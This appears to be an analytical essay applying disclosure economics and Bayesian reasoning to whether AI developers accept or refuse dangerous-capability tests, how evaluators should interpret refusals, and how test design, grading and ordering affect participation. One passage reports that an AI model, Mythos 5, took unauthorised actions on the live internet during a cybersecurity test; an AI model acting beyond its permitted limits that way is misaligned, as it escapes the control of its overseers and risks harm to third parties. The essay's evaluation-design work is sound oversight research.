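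An evaluator who ignores refusals leaves the probability that a refusing developer's model is dangerous at 20%. If the evaluator also assumes that developers who accept are as likely as any others to have a dangerous model, a clear result lowers the probability to 2.7% and an alarm raises it to 69.2%. A developer with a harmless model can expect 9.4% on average if it is tested, less than the 20% from refusing, so it accepts. A developer with a dangerous model can expect 62.6%, so it refuses.

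Once the evaluator notices that only developers with dangerous models refuse, it assigns a 100% probability of danger to any model whose developer refuses. Even a developer with a dangerous model then does better to take the test, since the test might wrongly clear the model. Eventually every developer accepts, and the evaluator gets the same results as from a compulsory test.

The test does not have to be good. With the weak screening test A, a developer with a dangerous model would end up at 30.2% on average if everyone accepted, which is still far better than 100%. It matters more that developers believe the evaluator would treat a refusal as proof of danger. They have to believe this without ever seeing it happen, because nobody refuses.

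### When the test has a cost

*Information Validates the Prior* adds a cost for taking the test. The agent, such as a job candidate or a manufacturer, may know its own quality only imperfectly. The market sees whether the agent took the test, and any result, and then pays the agent the quality it expects. In every equilibrium, agents take the test if their private information is better than some cutoff and decline it otherwise.

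In the simplest case, the test measures a model's safety score exactly. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and taking the test is as bad for a developer as losing 10 points, developers whose models score above 20 take it and those whose models score below 20 refuse. At exactly 20, a developer nets 10 points by taking the test and gets the same by refusing, because observers respond to a refusal by assuming the average score of those who refuse, which is also 10. Observers who see a refusal can therefore conclude that the score is below 20, but not that it is 0.

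Boyan Jovanovic, in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982), and Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), analysed costly disclosure of this kind. *Information Validates the Prior* extends the reasoning to tests that can give wrong results. At any cutoff between the extremes, the agent who is just willing to take the test rates its own quality above the refusers' average, but by no more than the cost of the test. If the test is free, there can be no gap, so everyone takes it and unravelling is complete. If the cost is small, a small group at the bottom refuses, and as it rises the refusers can include quite good models.

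By taking an imperfect test, the agent at the cutoff joins a group that is mostly better than itself, so it expects the result to lower the market's opinion of it. It takes the test anyway because the market would think even less of it if it refused.

The model can also have more than one equilibrium. Suppose taking test B is as bad for a developer as 25 percentage points of extra suspicion. If everyone accepts and the evaluator treats refusal as proof of danger, a developer with a dangerous model expects to lose 62.6 + 25 = 87.6 points by accepting and 100 by refusing, so it accepts. If everyone refuses, the evaluator learns nothing from a refusal, and suspicion of every developer stays at 20%. A developer with a harmless model could remove those 20 points of suspicion by taking the test, but the burden of taking it is 25 points. In either case, no developer has a reason to change. Refusing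 the same test, with the same burden, could therefore be strong evidence of danger in one industry and no evidence in another, depending on what people there have come to expect.

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009) takes up the separate question of whether sellers will do too much or too little voluntary testing when tests are costly. *Information Validates the Prior* points out that if test results only affect how buyers and sellers divide their gains, money spent on testing is wasted from society's point of view. This doesn't apply to dangerous-capability tests, because a developer that learns its model is dangerous can add safeguards before anyone gets hurt.

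The model also assumes that testing is equally burdensome for every agent. A large AI company can spare staff for a month of testing more easily than a small one, and some developers have more trade secrets to protect. A developer with a harmless AI model may well refuse because testing would be a heavy burden, while one with a dangerous model accepts because its burden is light. In practice, the evaluator needs to estimate how often each kind of developer refuses.

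### Putting a number on a refusal

Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous, and that developers refuse test B for half of the dangerous models and a tenth of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, they refuse the test for 100 dangerous ones and 80 harmless ones. A refusal therefore raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 55.6%. In terms of odds, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the odds of danger from 1:4 to 5:4.

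An acceptance is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio of 50/90 lowers the probability of danger to 12.2% before the test runs. The evaluator then updates again on the test result.

| What the evaluator sees | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer refuses | 100 | 80 | 55.6% |
| The developer accepts and B raises an alarm | 90 | 72 | 55.6% |
| The developer accepts and B comes out clear | 10 | 648 | 1.5% |

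With these refusal rates, a model that refuses test B happens to be exactly as likely to be dangerous as one that fails it. If the test were compulsory, a model that failed it would have a 69.2% probability of being dangerous. The probability is lower here because many of the dangerous models refuse the test.

The calculation assumes, as *Information Validates the Prior* does, that the result is independent of the developer's private information once we know whether the model is dangerous. This assumption can easily fail. A developer might run test B privately and accept the evaluator's offer only if the result is clear. If a repeat run always gives the same result, every official result will also be clear. The official result then adds no information beyond the acceptance, and the probability of danger is 2.7%. An evaluator who counted the acceptance and the clear result as separate evidence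 would arrive at 0.3%, which is far too low.

Developers of both dangerous and harmless models may refuse for reasons unrelated to danger, such as distrust of the evaluator's security. If 40% of all developers refuse for such reasons and the rest behave as before, developers with dangerous models refuse 70% of the time (40% plus half of the remaining 60%), and developers with harmless models refuse 46% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to about 1.5, and a refusal raises the probability of danger only to 27.6%.

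The evaluator can recover the lost information by finding out why each developer refused. The 1,000 models now produce 508 refusals, of which 400 have an unrelated reason. The probability that a model is dangerous is still 20% in that group and 55.6% among the other 108, as before. It is 27.6% only when the evaluator can't tell the two groups apart. Asking developers for their reasons helps only if the evaluator can check the answers, since a developer with a dangerous model has an incentive to claim an unrelated reason.

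An acceptance still lowers the probability of danger to 12.2%, because the unrelated refusals don't change the mix of dangerous and harmless models among those that accept. They remove the same proportion of each, which leaves the evaluator with fewer test results.

### Ignorance, secrecy and government orders

In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has the information. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers what happens when investors aren't sure whether a company's managers know anything. Suppose that one company in five has a dangerous product and that half of all companies hold a conclusive test result. Companies with good results publish them, while those with bad results or no results stay silent. Out of 1,000 companies, 600 are silent, and 200 of these have dangerous products, so the probability that a silent company's product is dangerous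 is 33.3%. A company with a bad result is better off staying silent, because publishing the result would raise that probability to 100%.

Dye's exception applies less directly to a refusable test. A manager without information has nothing to publish, but a developer that has never tested its own model can still accept an evaluator's test. If the test is free and observers treat refusals as proof of danger, such a developer will accept, because it expects to stay at 20% on average by doing so. Ignorance matters when uninformed developers have another reason to refuse. They might be unwilling to pay for a test they know so little about, or fear learning something that would oblige them to delay a release. Developers that know their models are dangerous can then refuse too, and observers can't tell the two groups apart by their refusals.

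Keeping offers secret undermines Milgrom's condition that the decision-maker can detect withholding. Suppose that an evaluator offers test B to only a quarter of all models and that the public sees results but not offers. Of 1,000 models, 750 receive no offer, and developers refuse the test for another 45 at the original refusal rates. The public sees 795 models without a result, of which 175 (22.0%) are dangerous. The evaluator knows which 45 were refused and puts the probability that each is dangerous at 55.6%. A developer that worries mostly about customers and investors therefore has much less to lose from refusing than one that worries about the evaluator.

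A government order that applies to every model prevents tests of dangerous and harmless models equally often. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the probability of danger stays at 20%.

An observer could, however, reasonably take an order that singles out particular models as a sign that officials considered them unusually capable. The export controls of June 2026 covered only Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, attributes them to national security concerns. If officials blocked half of all dangerous models and a tenth of harmless ones, an order would be as strong evidence of danger as a refusal would be if developers refused at those same rates. But the evidence would come from the officials' knowledge of the model and would not show whether the developer had something to hide.

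### What could the Mythos 5.1 refusal show?

Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 without prior testing by AISI is a hard case for the sceptical reading of refusals. Anthropic had not left AISI out before, so the omission is more informative than a refusal from a developer that always refuses. It suggests that something had changed, possibly the model, the company's relationship with AISI or American policy.

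A suspicious explanation is that Anthropic might have wanted to avoid another embarrassing report from AISI. In August, the institute had reported that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test, according to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*. Anthropic responded that the model's safeguards had been deliberately removed for the test and that it had been given internet access.

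A simpler possible explanation is that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, which would have excluded AISI whatever its tests were likely to find. The White House's reported request also supports this explanation, although nobody has confirmed a link.

The *Financial Times* reported that comparable American organisations received the model, which is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic was hiding a danger from experts. It is weaker evidence against the idea that Anthropic wanted to avoid publicity, since CAISI no longer publishes its research.

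How much a refusal should raise an observer's estimate of danger depends on why the developer refused. In the invented example, the observer starts with a 20% estimate that the model is dangerous and would raise it to 55.6% if the developer had refused freely. If, after seeing the refusal, the observer thinks it 80% likely that the cause was unrelated to the model's danger, the estimate should be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 55.6%, or about 27%. If the two explanations are equally likely, it should be about 38%. Given the US-only restriction, the lower figure seems more reasonable.

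The starting point of 20% is too low for Mythos 5.1 if "dangerous" means having capabilities that could enable severe harm. Anthropic openly described the model as one of its most capable in cybersecurity and biology and limited access for that reason, so people could infer that it was powerful without a refusal. AISI could have independently measured how powerful it was and whether it would again act outside the limits of a test. The refusal is little evidence about either, and AISI lost the results that would have helped answer those questions.

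A second refusal would be easier to interpret. If the American government has dropped its request, a developer that still withholds its next model from AISI will have one fewer unrelated reason to do so. An observer could reasonably move their estimate closer to 55.6%.

### Do people draw the sceptical inference?

Unravelling requires an audience that treats silence as a bad sign. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. In a simple game, senders had private information and decided whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed, to check whether senders who withheld information expected to get away with it and whether receivers who acted too trustingly actually held trusting beliefs.

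Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling stopped partway. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback. Both their actions and their stated beliefs showed this, so they weren't simply failing to act on a suspicion.

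A small example shows why the two kinds of behaviour are consistent with each other. Suppose the sender's information is a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The receiver tries to guess it, and the sender wants the guess to be high. A fully sceptical receiver guesses 1 when the sender is silent, so a sender with any higher number does better to reveal it. A receiver who treats silence as no news guesses 3, so senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by staying silent. The numbers they hide average only 1.5, so the receiver's guess is twice what it should be.

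Too little scepticism would have the same effect on test B. With the refusal rates used earlier, a developer who accepts the test for a dangerous model can expect the evaluator's estimate to end up at about 50%. Accepting is slightly better for the developer if the evaluator would correctly move to 55.6% after a refusal, but refusing is much better if the evaluator would move only to 30%. An evaluator who underreacts to refusals will therefore probably see more of them from the developers whose models most need testing.

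It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI testing. The staff of a testing institute know the industry and consider developers' motives as part of their job, so they may be more sceptical than participants in a laboratory game, though customers, investors and ministers may not be. The finding about feedback is more worrying, because receivers have a chance to learn from their mistakes when they repeatedly find out what the sender withheld, but few refusals by AI developers are known, and outsiders seldom discover what the refused test would have found.

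An observer who has learned to be suspicious of silence in general could easily make the opposite mistake and conclude too much from a refusal like the one over Mythos 5.1. The laboratory senders made their own decisions, while AI developers may be following an order or protecting a secret.

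## How demanding can a test be before the developer refuses it?

A developer accepts a test if it expects to do at least as well by taking it as by refusing. Its choice depends on how likely an alarm is, how much an alarm would harm it, what a clear result is worth and what happens to developers that refuse. A test that detects more danger isn't always harder to accept, and an evaluator can sometimes attract more developers by making the test harder to pass.

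### The acceptance condition

For a test with two results, the developer accepts if

P(alarm) × payoff after an alarm + P(clear) × payoff after a clear + S − c ≥ payoff from refusing.

Here c is what the developer loses by taking the test, including staff time, delay and exposed secrets. S is the value of being able to stop later, since a developer that is allowed to decline the next test risks less by accepting this one. The payoff from refusing depends on the refusal rule. The developer uses its own estimate of the probability of an alarm, which is 26% for test B if the developer is uninformed.

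Suppose the regulator restricts any model whose probability of danger reaches 50%, which costs the developer 100. A clear result on test B earns the developer G, perhaps from customers who trust the model more. Testing is free, refusing has no consequence, and no other test will follow, so S is zero. An alarm on B raises the probability of danger to 69.2%, past the regulator's limit. An uninformed developer therefore accepts if

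0.74 × G − 0.26 × 100 ≥ 0,

which requires G to be at least about 35.

The same developer would accept test A without being offered anything in return. Even an alarm leaves the probability of danger at 42.9%, which is too low for the regulator to restrict the model. Test A alone therefore changes no decision, but its result can change whether the developer is willing to take test B afterwards.

| Test | Alarm rate for dangerous and harmless models | Chance of an alarm | Smallest G at which an uninformed developer accepts |
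|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 60% and 20% | 28% | 0, because an alarm has no consequence |
| A test with few false alarms | 50% and 1% | 10.8% | 12 |
| A perfect test | 100% and 0% | 20% | 25 |
| Test B | 90% and 10% | 26% | 35 |

The perfect test is more informative than test B, yet the developer needs a smaller reward to take it because it never raises a false alarm. Removing false alarms makes a test easier to accept, but catching more dangerous models makes it harder to accept, at least for a developer that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous.

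The developer's choice also depends on its reputation. If the regulator puts the probability of danger at 60%, refusing leaves the developer with a sure loss of 100. Test B would clear its model 42% of the time, lowering the probability to 14.3%, so the developer accepts even if G is zero. A regulator with a fixed limit may thus find that the developers it already suspects are eager to be tested, while those it trusts have little reason to agree.

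Informed developers differ much more from each other. If the regulator restricts every model that triggers an alarm on B, a developer with a harmless model accepts the test once G reaches 11, while one with a dangerous model refuses until G reaches 900. Between those values only harmless models take the test, so every alarm is false. A regulator who knows this will be tempted to ignore the alarms, and if developers expect that, those with dangerous models will take the test too. To deter them, the regulator has to commit to acting on alarms it believes are false.

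### When developers dislike uncertainty

A regulator may have a fixed limit, but customers and investors usually react more strongly as their suspicion grows. If each further point of suspicion hurts a developer more than the last, the developer will dislike not knowing how others will see it, even if it expects their opinion to stay the same on average. Economists call this aversion to perception risk.

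Rosar and Schulte (2011), in *Imperfect private information and the design of information-generating mechanisms*, give the example of a software producer deciding whether to show its source code to safety assessors. The producer can't be sure what they will find, because the code may contain bugs it has missed or parts that someone else wrote. Buyers will hold a refusal against the producer, but it may still prefer the steady demand that follows a refusal to a gamble between very high and very low demand, since rapid changes in output are expensive.

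Suppose a developer's loss is the square of the percentage probability that observers assign to danger. At 20% the loss is 400. If an uninformed developer takes test B, that probability has a 26% chance of rising to 69.2% and a 74% chance of falling to 2.7%, for an average loss of about 1,250. The average probability is still 20%, but the loss increases far more in the bad outcome than it decreases in the good one. Rosar and Schulte prove that an agent with no private information refuses every informative test for this reason. If the agent knows its type perfectly, the unravelling argument works and the designer can learn everything. Their paper studies agents between these extremes, who have an imperfect idea of what the test will find.

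Rosar (2017), in *Test design under voluntary participation*, asks which test lets the designer learn most about such an agent. For a large class of preferences, the best test has only two results and produces no false positives. A positive result here is good news, so a false positive is a bad agent that passes, whereas in medicine it is usually a false alarm. For AI models, the best test would therefore never clear a dangerous model, though it could still flag a safe one.

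An invented example shows why the two errors have such different effects. Half of all developers are confident and half are worried. The confident ones have dangerous models 5% of the time and the worried ones 35% of the time, so the overall rate is still 20%. Observers assume that anyone who refuses is worried and put the probability of danger at 35%, for a loss of 1,225. Three tests would have the following results among 1,000 models.

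| Test | Who accepts | What the evaluator sees | Average squared error of its estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Only the confident | 475 clears, 25 alarms, and 500 refusals at 35% | 0.114 |
| No false clears, 27% false alarms | Everyone | 587 clears at 0% and 413 alarms at 48% | 0.103 |
| No false alarms, 71% false clears | Everyone | 942 clears at 15% and 58 alarms at 100% | 0.120 |

Without any test, the error would be 0.160. Worried developers refuse a perfect test because an alarm would prove that their model is dangerous. If the evaluator lets some harmless models trigger alarms too, so that a model that triggers one has only a 48% chance of being dangerous, worried developers will accept a test that catches all 200 dangerous models. If the evaluator instead lets some dangerous models pass, an alarm still proves danger, so worried developers will accept the test only if it raises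 so few alarms that it misses 142 of the 200.

An evaluator can therefore attract more developers by making the test harder to pass, because failing carries less stigma when more good agents fail. Rosar and Schulte point out this curious feature of their result. Bertola (2026), in *Equilibrium Self-Selection in Pass-Fail Tests*, similarly concludes that people with low productivity may find a difficult test more appealing as it gets harder.

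Allowing more than two results would not help the designer. Suppose a test could return clear, doubtful or alarm. Rosar and Schulte hold the clear result fixed and ask how to divide the remaining cases between doubtful and alarm. This is the original problem on a smaller scale and has the same answer, so a dangerous model should never get "doubtful", the better of the two results. "Doubtful" then proves a model harmless just as "clear" does, and the designer might as well merge them.

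However, getting everyone to accept can be optimal only if agents know a great deal about their own type, as in the example, where worried developers are seven times as likely as confident ones to have a dangerous model. If the probabilities were 25% for worried developers and 15% for confident ones, even confident developers would refuse a perfect test, because they would expect to lose 1,500 by taking it and 625 by refusing. They would accept a test without false clears if it raised a false alarm for about a quarter of harmless models. Rosar and Schulte show that in such cases the designer should get only the confident agents to accept and let the worried ones refuse. The designer loses the worried agents' test results, but learns from each agent's choice whether it is worried or confident, and can use a more accurate test on those who accept.

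Many AI evaluators will consider a missed danger far worse than a false alarm. Rosar finds that the same type of test remains optimal even when one error harms the designer more than the other.

Such a test is harder to build. Capability tests usually err by missing abilities, the kind of error that Rosar's result rules out, as when poor tools hid what GPT-4 Turbo could do. An evaluator could come closer by working harder to bring out the model's abilities and by counting partial success as an alarm, but some false clears would remain. In the example, an alarm also leaves the probability of danger just below 50%, so a regulator with a 50% limit would not act on it. The test would be useful mainly for clearing models and for deciding which of the others need a closer look.

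There is some evidence that people avoid tests whose results they can't keep private. In Bardey and De Donder's laboratory experiment on genetic testing, few participants took the test when they had to disclose the result, and more took it when disclosure required their consent. Companies may be less risk-averse than patients, but a start-up whose next funding round depends on one model could be at least as cautious.

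### Reporting fewer details

An evaluator can also make a developer more likely to accept a test by measuring the model precisely but reporting the result roughly. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) studies a certifier that wants the public to learn as much as possible about products whose sellers know their exact quality. Sellers pay a fixed cost to apply, so those with middling products may not apply if the certifier will publish an exact, unimpressive score.

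In the earlier example, safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and developers accept a test that costs them 10 points only if their models score above 20. If the evaluator instead reports only "pass" for scores between 10 and 20, and exact scores above 20, the public assumes that a model with a "pass" scores 15 and that a refuser's model scores 5. The difference exactly covers the cost of testing, so developers whose models score between 10 and 20 also accept. The public does not learn these models' exact scores, but previously it could not tell them apart from the worst models. The average squared error of its estimates falls by three quarters.

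Harbaugh and Rasmusen call this an honours scheme, because only the best get individual marks. They prove that either an honours scheme or pass-fail grading always beats exact grading when applying is costly. When quality is evenly spread, the honours scheme does best, and pass-fail beats exact grading only if applying costs more than about 31 points. Pass-fail can be the best scheme if most products are low quality and applying is expensive.

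Their explanation implies that certifiers will report fine grades when they don't need the seller's consent. Environmental labels fit this prediction. Of 174 voluntary labels in rich countries for which they found data, only five used exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did. For household appliances, the American government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, whereas its mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the product's energy use. Five mandatory labels are a small sample, and governments may have other reasons for choosing finer grades.

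An AI evaluator should therefore consider publishing less before it cuts back on testing. It could run test B in full, publish only whether the model passed, and share the details only with the regulator. This would not reassure a developer that mainly fears the regulator. It also works less well for a developer that doesn't know its model's score, because Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that sellers can predict exactly which grade they will get.

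### Offering a choice of tests

An evaluator might offer the developer several tests, rather than a single test to accept or refuse, and learn something from the choice. *Designing the Optimal Menu of Tests* (Hancart, 2022) analyses a decision-maker who must accept or reject an agent and can run only one test. The agent knows its own type, always wants to be accepted and picks the test from a menu.

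In the simplest case, models are either dangerous or harmless, and developers know which. The evaluator then gains nothing by offering a choice of tests. The best menu never needs more tests than there are acceptable types of model, and here only the harmless type is acceptable, so one test is enough. If the evaluator offered more, a developer with a dangerous model would choose whichever test gave it the best chance of approval.

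A weaker test can be useful when the stronger test ranks some acceptable agents below unacceptable ones. Hancart gives the example of a university that lets applicants opt out of a standardised exam because some good students do badly on it. Dangerous-capability tests may have a similar defect. They measure what a model can do, but the decision to release it also depends on its safeguards and customers.

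Suppose that of 1,000 models, 700 are weak and harmless, 200 are dangerous general models, and 100 are highly capable security tools that are safe because their developers will sell them only to vetted customers. A strong capability test clears all of the weak models, two thirds of the dangerous ones and only half of the security tools. If every model must take the test, the regulator approves 50 of the security tools and about 133 of the dangerous models.

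If developers can opt out, all those with security tools do so, as do half of those with dangerous models. The regulator then has 100 of each among the untested models. If it weighs the two errors equally, it has no reason to prefer approving or rejecting them, and it approves two thirds at random. Developers with dangerous models therefore have a two-thirds chance of approval whether they take the test or opt out. The regulator still approves about 133 dangerous models, but it also approves 67 security tools, 17 more than before.

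Some dangerous models must opt out for this to work. If only security tools opted out, the regulator would approve everyone who did, and the remaining dangerous models would then opt out too. The regulator keeps the two groups in balance by approving at random, but few regulators could publicly defend a lottery that approves some dangerous models. In practice, it would make more sense to offer the security companies a different test that checks whether they really vet their customers.

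Hancart also considers tests that each examine one quality, such as a job candidate's technical or managerial skill. The employer should let the candidate choose a test if it would hire someone who excelled at either skill. If it needs both skills, offering a choice may do harm. AI regulators usually need a model to be safe on both tests, because a model that is harmless in biology may still be dangerous in cybersecurity. A developer that could choose between those tests could avoid the one it expected to fail. A staged evaluation can offer both tests in turn, which Hancart's decision-maker cannot do.

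### Rewarding accurate self-declaration

The items on a menu can differ in their stakes as well as their difficulty. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) studies a regulator that offers contracts to agents such as drug companies. Each contract sets a fee, a pass mark and a reward for passing. A company doesn't know whether its drug works, but it has a private estimate of how likely that is. The regulator wants to apply a stricter standard to companies whose drugs are less likely to work.

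By offering a choice of contracts, an evaluator can learn roughly how likely a developer thinks its model is to be dangerous before running the test. In an invented example for test B, a bold contract costs the developer 100 and pays 200 for a clear result, while a modest one costs 10 and pays 50. A developer that thinks its model is 20% likely to be dangerous expects a clear result 74% of the time, so it chooses the bold contract, which gains it 48 on average, over the modest one, which gains it 27. A developer whose estimate is 60% chooses the modest contract, because it expects to gain 11 from that one and lose 16 on the bold one. Developers switch from bold to modest at 37.5% and refuse both above 87.5%.

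Shi and colleagues show how to build menus in which every agent picks the contract meant for it. The regulator then makes no more errors than it would if it could see each agent's private estimate, and it can make the extra cost over a single contract as small as it likes. They assume, though, that agents care only about their average winnings. Risk-averse developers might choose the modest contract even when they were confident, and the evaluator would mistake their caution for a lack of confidence. An AI regulator would also find it hard to set the rewards, because the main reward for passing is often access to a market that it doesn't control. When rewards are fixed, Shi and colleagues find that the test limits which estimates the regulator can elicit, and at what cost.

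*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) describes a more direct approach, in which a company declares where it will use an AI system and an auditor draws test cases from that declaration. Because the company is tempted to overstate the easy uses, an enforcement agency later compares the declaration with real traffic. The agency charges a penalty based on a proper scoring rule, a formula under which an honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty.

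The penalty makes large lies unprofitable, but small ones remain tempting because a small exaggeration improves the company's chance of certification roughly in proportion to its size, while the penalty grows with the square of that size. Suppose a system has two uses, with failure rates of 1% and 21%. If the weight on the penalty is 50 times the value of certification, then by deVadoss's general bound the company can hide at most 2 percentage points of failure. Lowering that limit to 1 point requires a weight of 200 times the value of certification, though smaller weights may suffice if the chance of certification changes smoothly with the declaration. All the paper's numerical evidence comes from simulations.

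An evaluator could adapt the idea by asking developers to state the chance of an alarm before test B runs. If the penalty is the squared error, an informed developer with a dangerous model expects a penalty of 0.09 if it honestly says 90% and 0.73 if it claims 10%. The evaluator can multiply both penalties by a number large enough to deter the lie. But a developer that can refuse the test can also refuse to forecast, so a heavy penalty for bad forecasts may drive away the developers whose information the evaluator most wants.

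### What should happen after a refusal?

Every calculation so far has depended on how much the developer loses by refusing. In the example with a fixed 50% limit, suppose that loss is now F. An uninformed developer accepts test B if 0.74 × G − 26 ≥ −F. Once F reaches 26, it accepts even if a clear result is worth nothing to it. Raising F above 26 therefore gains no more acceptances from uninformed developers, though it may from informed ones. A developer that knows its model is dangerous expects to lose 90 from the test, so it will refuse unless F is at least 90.

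Some developers will refuse the test under any rule, for reasons unrelated to danger. If they again make up 40% of developers, they account for 400 of every 1,000 models, 320 of them harmless. The losses from refusing in this table are invented, except for the 100, which is the loss already assigned to a finding of danger.

| Refusal rule | Cost of refusing | Smallest G at which an uninformed developer accepts B | Total cost to the 320 harmless models |
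|---|---|---|---|
| Presume that the model is dangerous | 100 | 0 | 32,000 |
| Require extra safeguards | 20 | 8 | 6,400 |
| Delay the release | 10 | 22 | 3,200 |
| No consequence | 0 | 35 | 0 |

If every developer who can accept the test does so under the strictest rule, the only refusals left are the 400 with unrelated reasons. Just 20% of those models are dangerous, so a regulator that presumed danger would be wrong four times in five. Rosar and Schulte note that agents know their own type only imperfectly, so the worst an observer can reasonably infer from a refusal is that the agent has an unfavourable private estimate. A regulator that treats refusal as proof of danger therefore penalises developers more than the evidence justifies.

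That may still be worthwhile if the harm from a dangerous model is great enough, as long as the regulator recognises what it is doing. The European Union's fine for withholding access is a penalty of this kind, since it punishes the refusal itself and doesn't require a finding about the model.

A delay burdens honest developers less, but it protects the public only if somebody uses the time. It also favours companies that can afford to wait. If refusal has no consequence, no honest developer is penalised, but the 80 dangerous models stay on the market untested.

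Requiring extra safeguards after a refusal looks like the best general rule of the four. The safeguards reduce the harm an untested model could do, whatever the reason for the refusal, and they burden the developer of a harmless model much less than a presumption of danger would. A developer that knows its model is dangerous would probably choose the safeguards over the test. The evaluator would then learn less about the model, but the model would have protections it would otherwise lack. The rule is weakest when a developer already has strong safeguards, because refusing the test would add almost no burden.

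Regulators can also reduce the number of refusals that aren't meant to hide a dangerous model. A developer worried about the security of its weights could take the test in its own building, and one under a government order could show the order and postpone the test. Such exceptions have to be narrow enough that a developer with a dangerous model can't easily use them. They are needed for cases like the release of Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic left out the British testers because the US government had asked it to, presuming that the model was dangerous would have punished the company for its government's request.

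Any rule on refusals affects developers' choices only if they know about it in advance. Chen and Jin (2025) note in *Voluntary Report of Standardized Test Scores* that when university applicants can choose whether to report exam scores, some with otherwise strong applications may underestimate the penalty for leaving them out. Reputable AI companies could likewise underestimate the penalty for refusing a test if regulators decide case by case how to treat refusals. They would have less excuse if the regulator published the rule before making any offers.

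## In what order should the tests be offered?

Evaluators usually start with cheap tests and keep the expensive ones for models that seem to need them. This saves money and can give early warning of danger. But a developer that can refuse tests also learns from the cheap ones, and after a bad result it may decline the expensive test that would have shown whether the model is dangerous. Whether the cheap tests should come first therefore depends on what happens to a developer that refuses the rest.

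### Why start with the cheap test?

Suppose that test A costs 1 to run and test B costs 10, and that developers must take whatever test the evaluator chooses. Running B on all 1,000 models in the running example costs 10,000 and catches 180 of the 200 dangerous ones. If the evaluator runs A on every model and B only on the 280 that trigger an alarm, the total cost falls to 3,800. But the evaluator then catches only 108 dangerous models, because A clears 80 of the 200 and they never reach B.

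A more sensitive screening test would recover most of that loss. If A raised an alarm for 95% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones, 510 models would go on to B. The total cost would be 6,100 and the evaluator would catch 171 dangerous models. Many false alarms are acceptable in a screening test because B will correct most of them, but no later test will catch a dangerous model that A has cleared.

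Quick tests can also run earlier. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an association of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, describes companies that run quick benchmarks during training. If scores jump in a risky area, the company can test more thoroughly and tighten security before training ends.

Tests can be ordered by how soon each danger could arise, as well as by cost. The Forum points out that amateurs can misuse a model widely only after its release, so tests for that danger can wait until close to the launch. Even before release, a model that acts on its own could cause trouble inside the company, and a sophisticated attacker could steal the model's weights. Tests for those dangers should come early even if they are expensive.

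### Tiered testing in practice

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* as a template policy for developers whose models are well behind the best. It sets out two tiers of tests. The developer first runs low-cost benchmarks of general abilities, such as mathematics and programming, and of skills closer to danger, such as troubleshooting laboratory protocols and finding software flaws. If the model reaches the threshold on any of these benchmarks, or the developer has trained it specially on chemical or biological data, the developer moves on to intensive evaluations. These might have non-experts attempt safe tasks that resemble weapons work, with and without the model's help.

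METR leaves the thresholds blank but suggests setting them well below the scores of human experts and the leading models of early 2024. On one set of laboratory-protocol questions, for example, human experts score 79% and GPT-4o scores 57.4%. Many models now outscore the early 2024 leaders, so a developer that kept thresholds that low would probably send most of its new models to the intensive tests and save little.

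After the first intensive evaluation, the developer repeats the process for any model trained with at least four times as much effective compute as the last one evaluated. It also repeats the process at least every six months, because better tools and techniques can make an existing model more capable.

Under the template, a developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability must still add the safeguards that capability would require, or halt development until it can. A developer that follows the policy therefore gains nothing by skipping the intensive tests after a bad benchmark score, which makes it safe to run the less intensive tests first. However, a company that adopts the template voluntarily can also amend it.

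The Frontier Model Forum describes three types of assessment, which differ greatly in cost.

| Assessment | Question it answers | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Is the model weaker than one already judged safe? | Days |
| Bottleneck | Can it do something whose difficulty now holds attackers back? | A few days to a couple of weeks |
| Threat simulation | Does it help people carry out a realistic imitation of an attack? | No set time, but extremely resource-intensive |

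A developer could work down the table and stop once an assessment showed that the risk was acceptable, but the Forum calls this sequence a conceptual framework and says that developers often run the assessments in parallel or go back and forth between them. It finds that the assessments play a similar role in the safety frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, where they check for capabilities that the company has specified in advance. It doesn't say that any of the six requires a particular order. Its examples include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so some companies may have adopted firmer rules since.

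This flexibility is useful because parallel tests finish sooner and deep tests help evaluators calibrate cheap ones. An evaluator who never runs B on the models that A cleared can't find out how many dangerous ones A misses. Suppose the evaluator picks 72 of the 720 cleared models at random and runs B on them. 8 of them are likely to be dangerous, so B will raise about 14 alarms, compared with about 7 if all 72 were harmless. The evaluator can infer from the extra alarms that A lets dangerous models through.

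The American scheme under Executive Order 14409 is also tiered. The government asks for a model only after the model has crossed the threshold on the classified benchmark, which is when the developer has the most reason to refuse.

### How a cheap first test can backfire

An uninformed developer again faces a regulator that restricts any model whose probability of danger reaches 50%. The developer loses 100 if its model is restricted and gains 50 from a clear result on B. Testing is free, and refusing has no consequence.

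If the evaluator offers B first, the developer has a 74% chance of gaining 50 and a 26% chance of losing 100. It expects to gain 11, so it accepts, and the regulator catches 90% of dangerous models. Offering A afterwards would not change any decision, because a model that failed B stays above the 50% limit even if it passes A. A model that passed B stays far below the limit even if it fails A.

If the evaluator offers A first, the developer accepts, since no result on A alone can lead to a restriction. The developer's next choice depends on the result.

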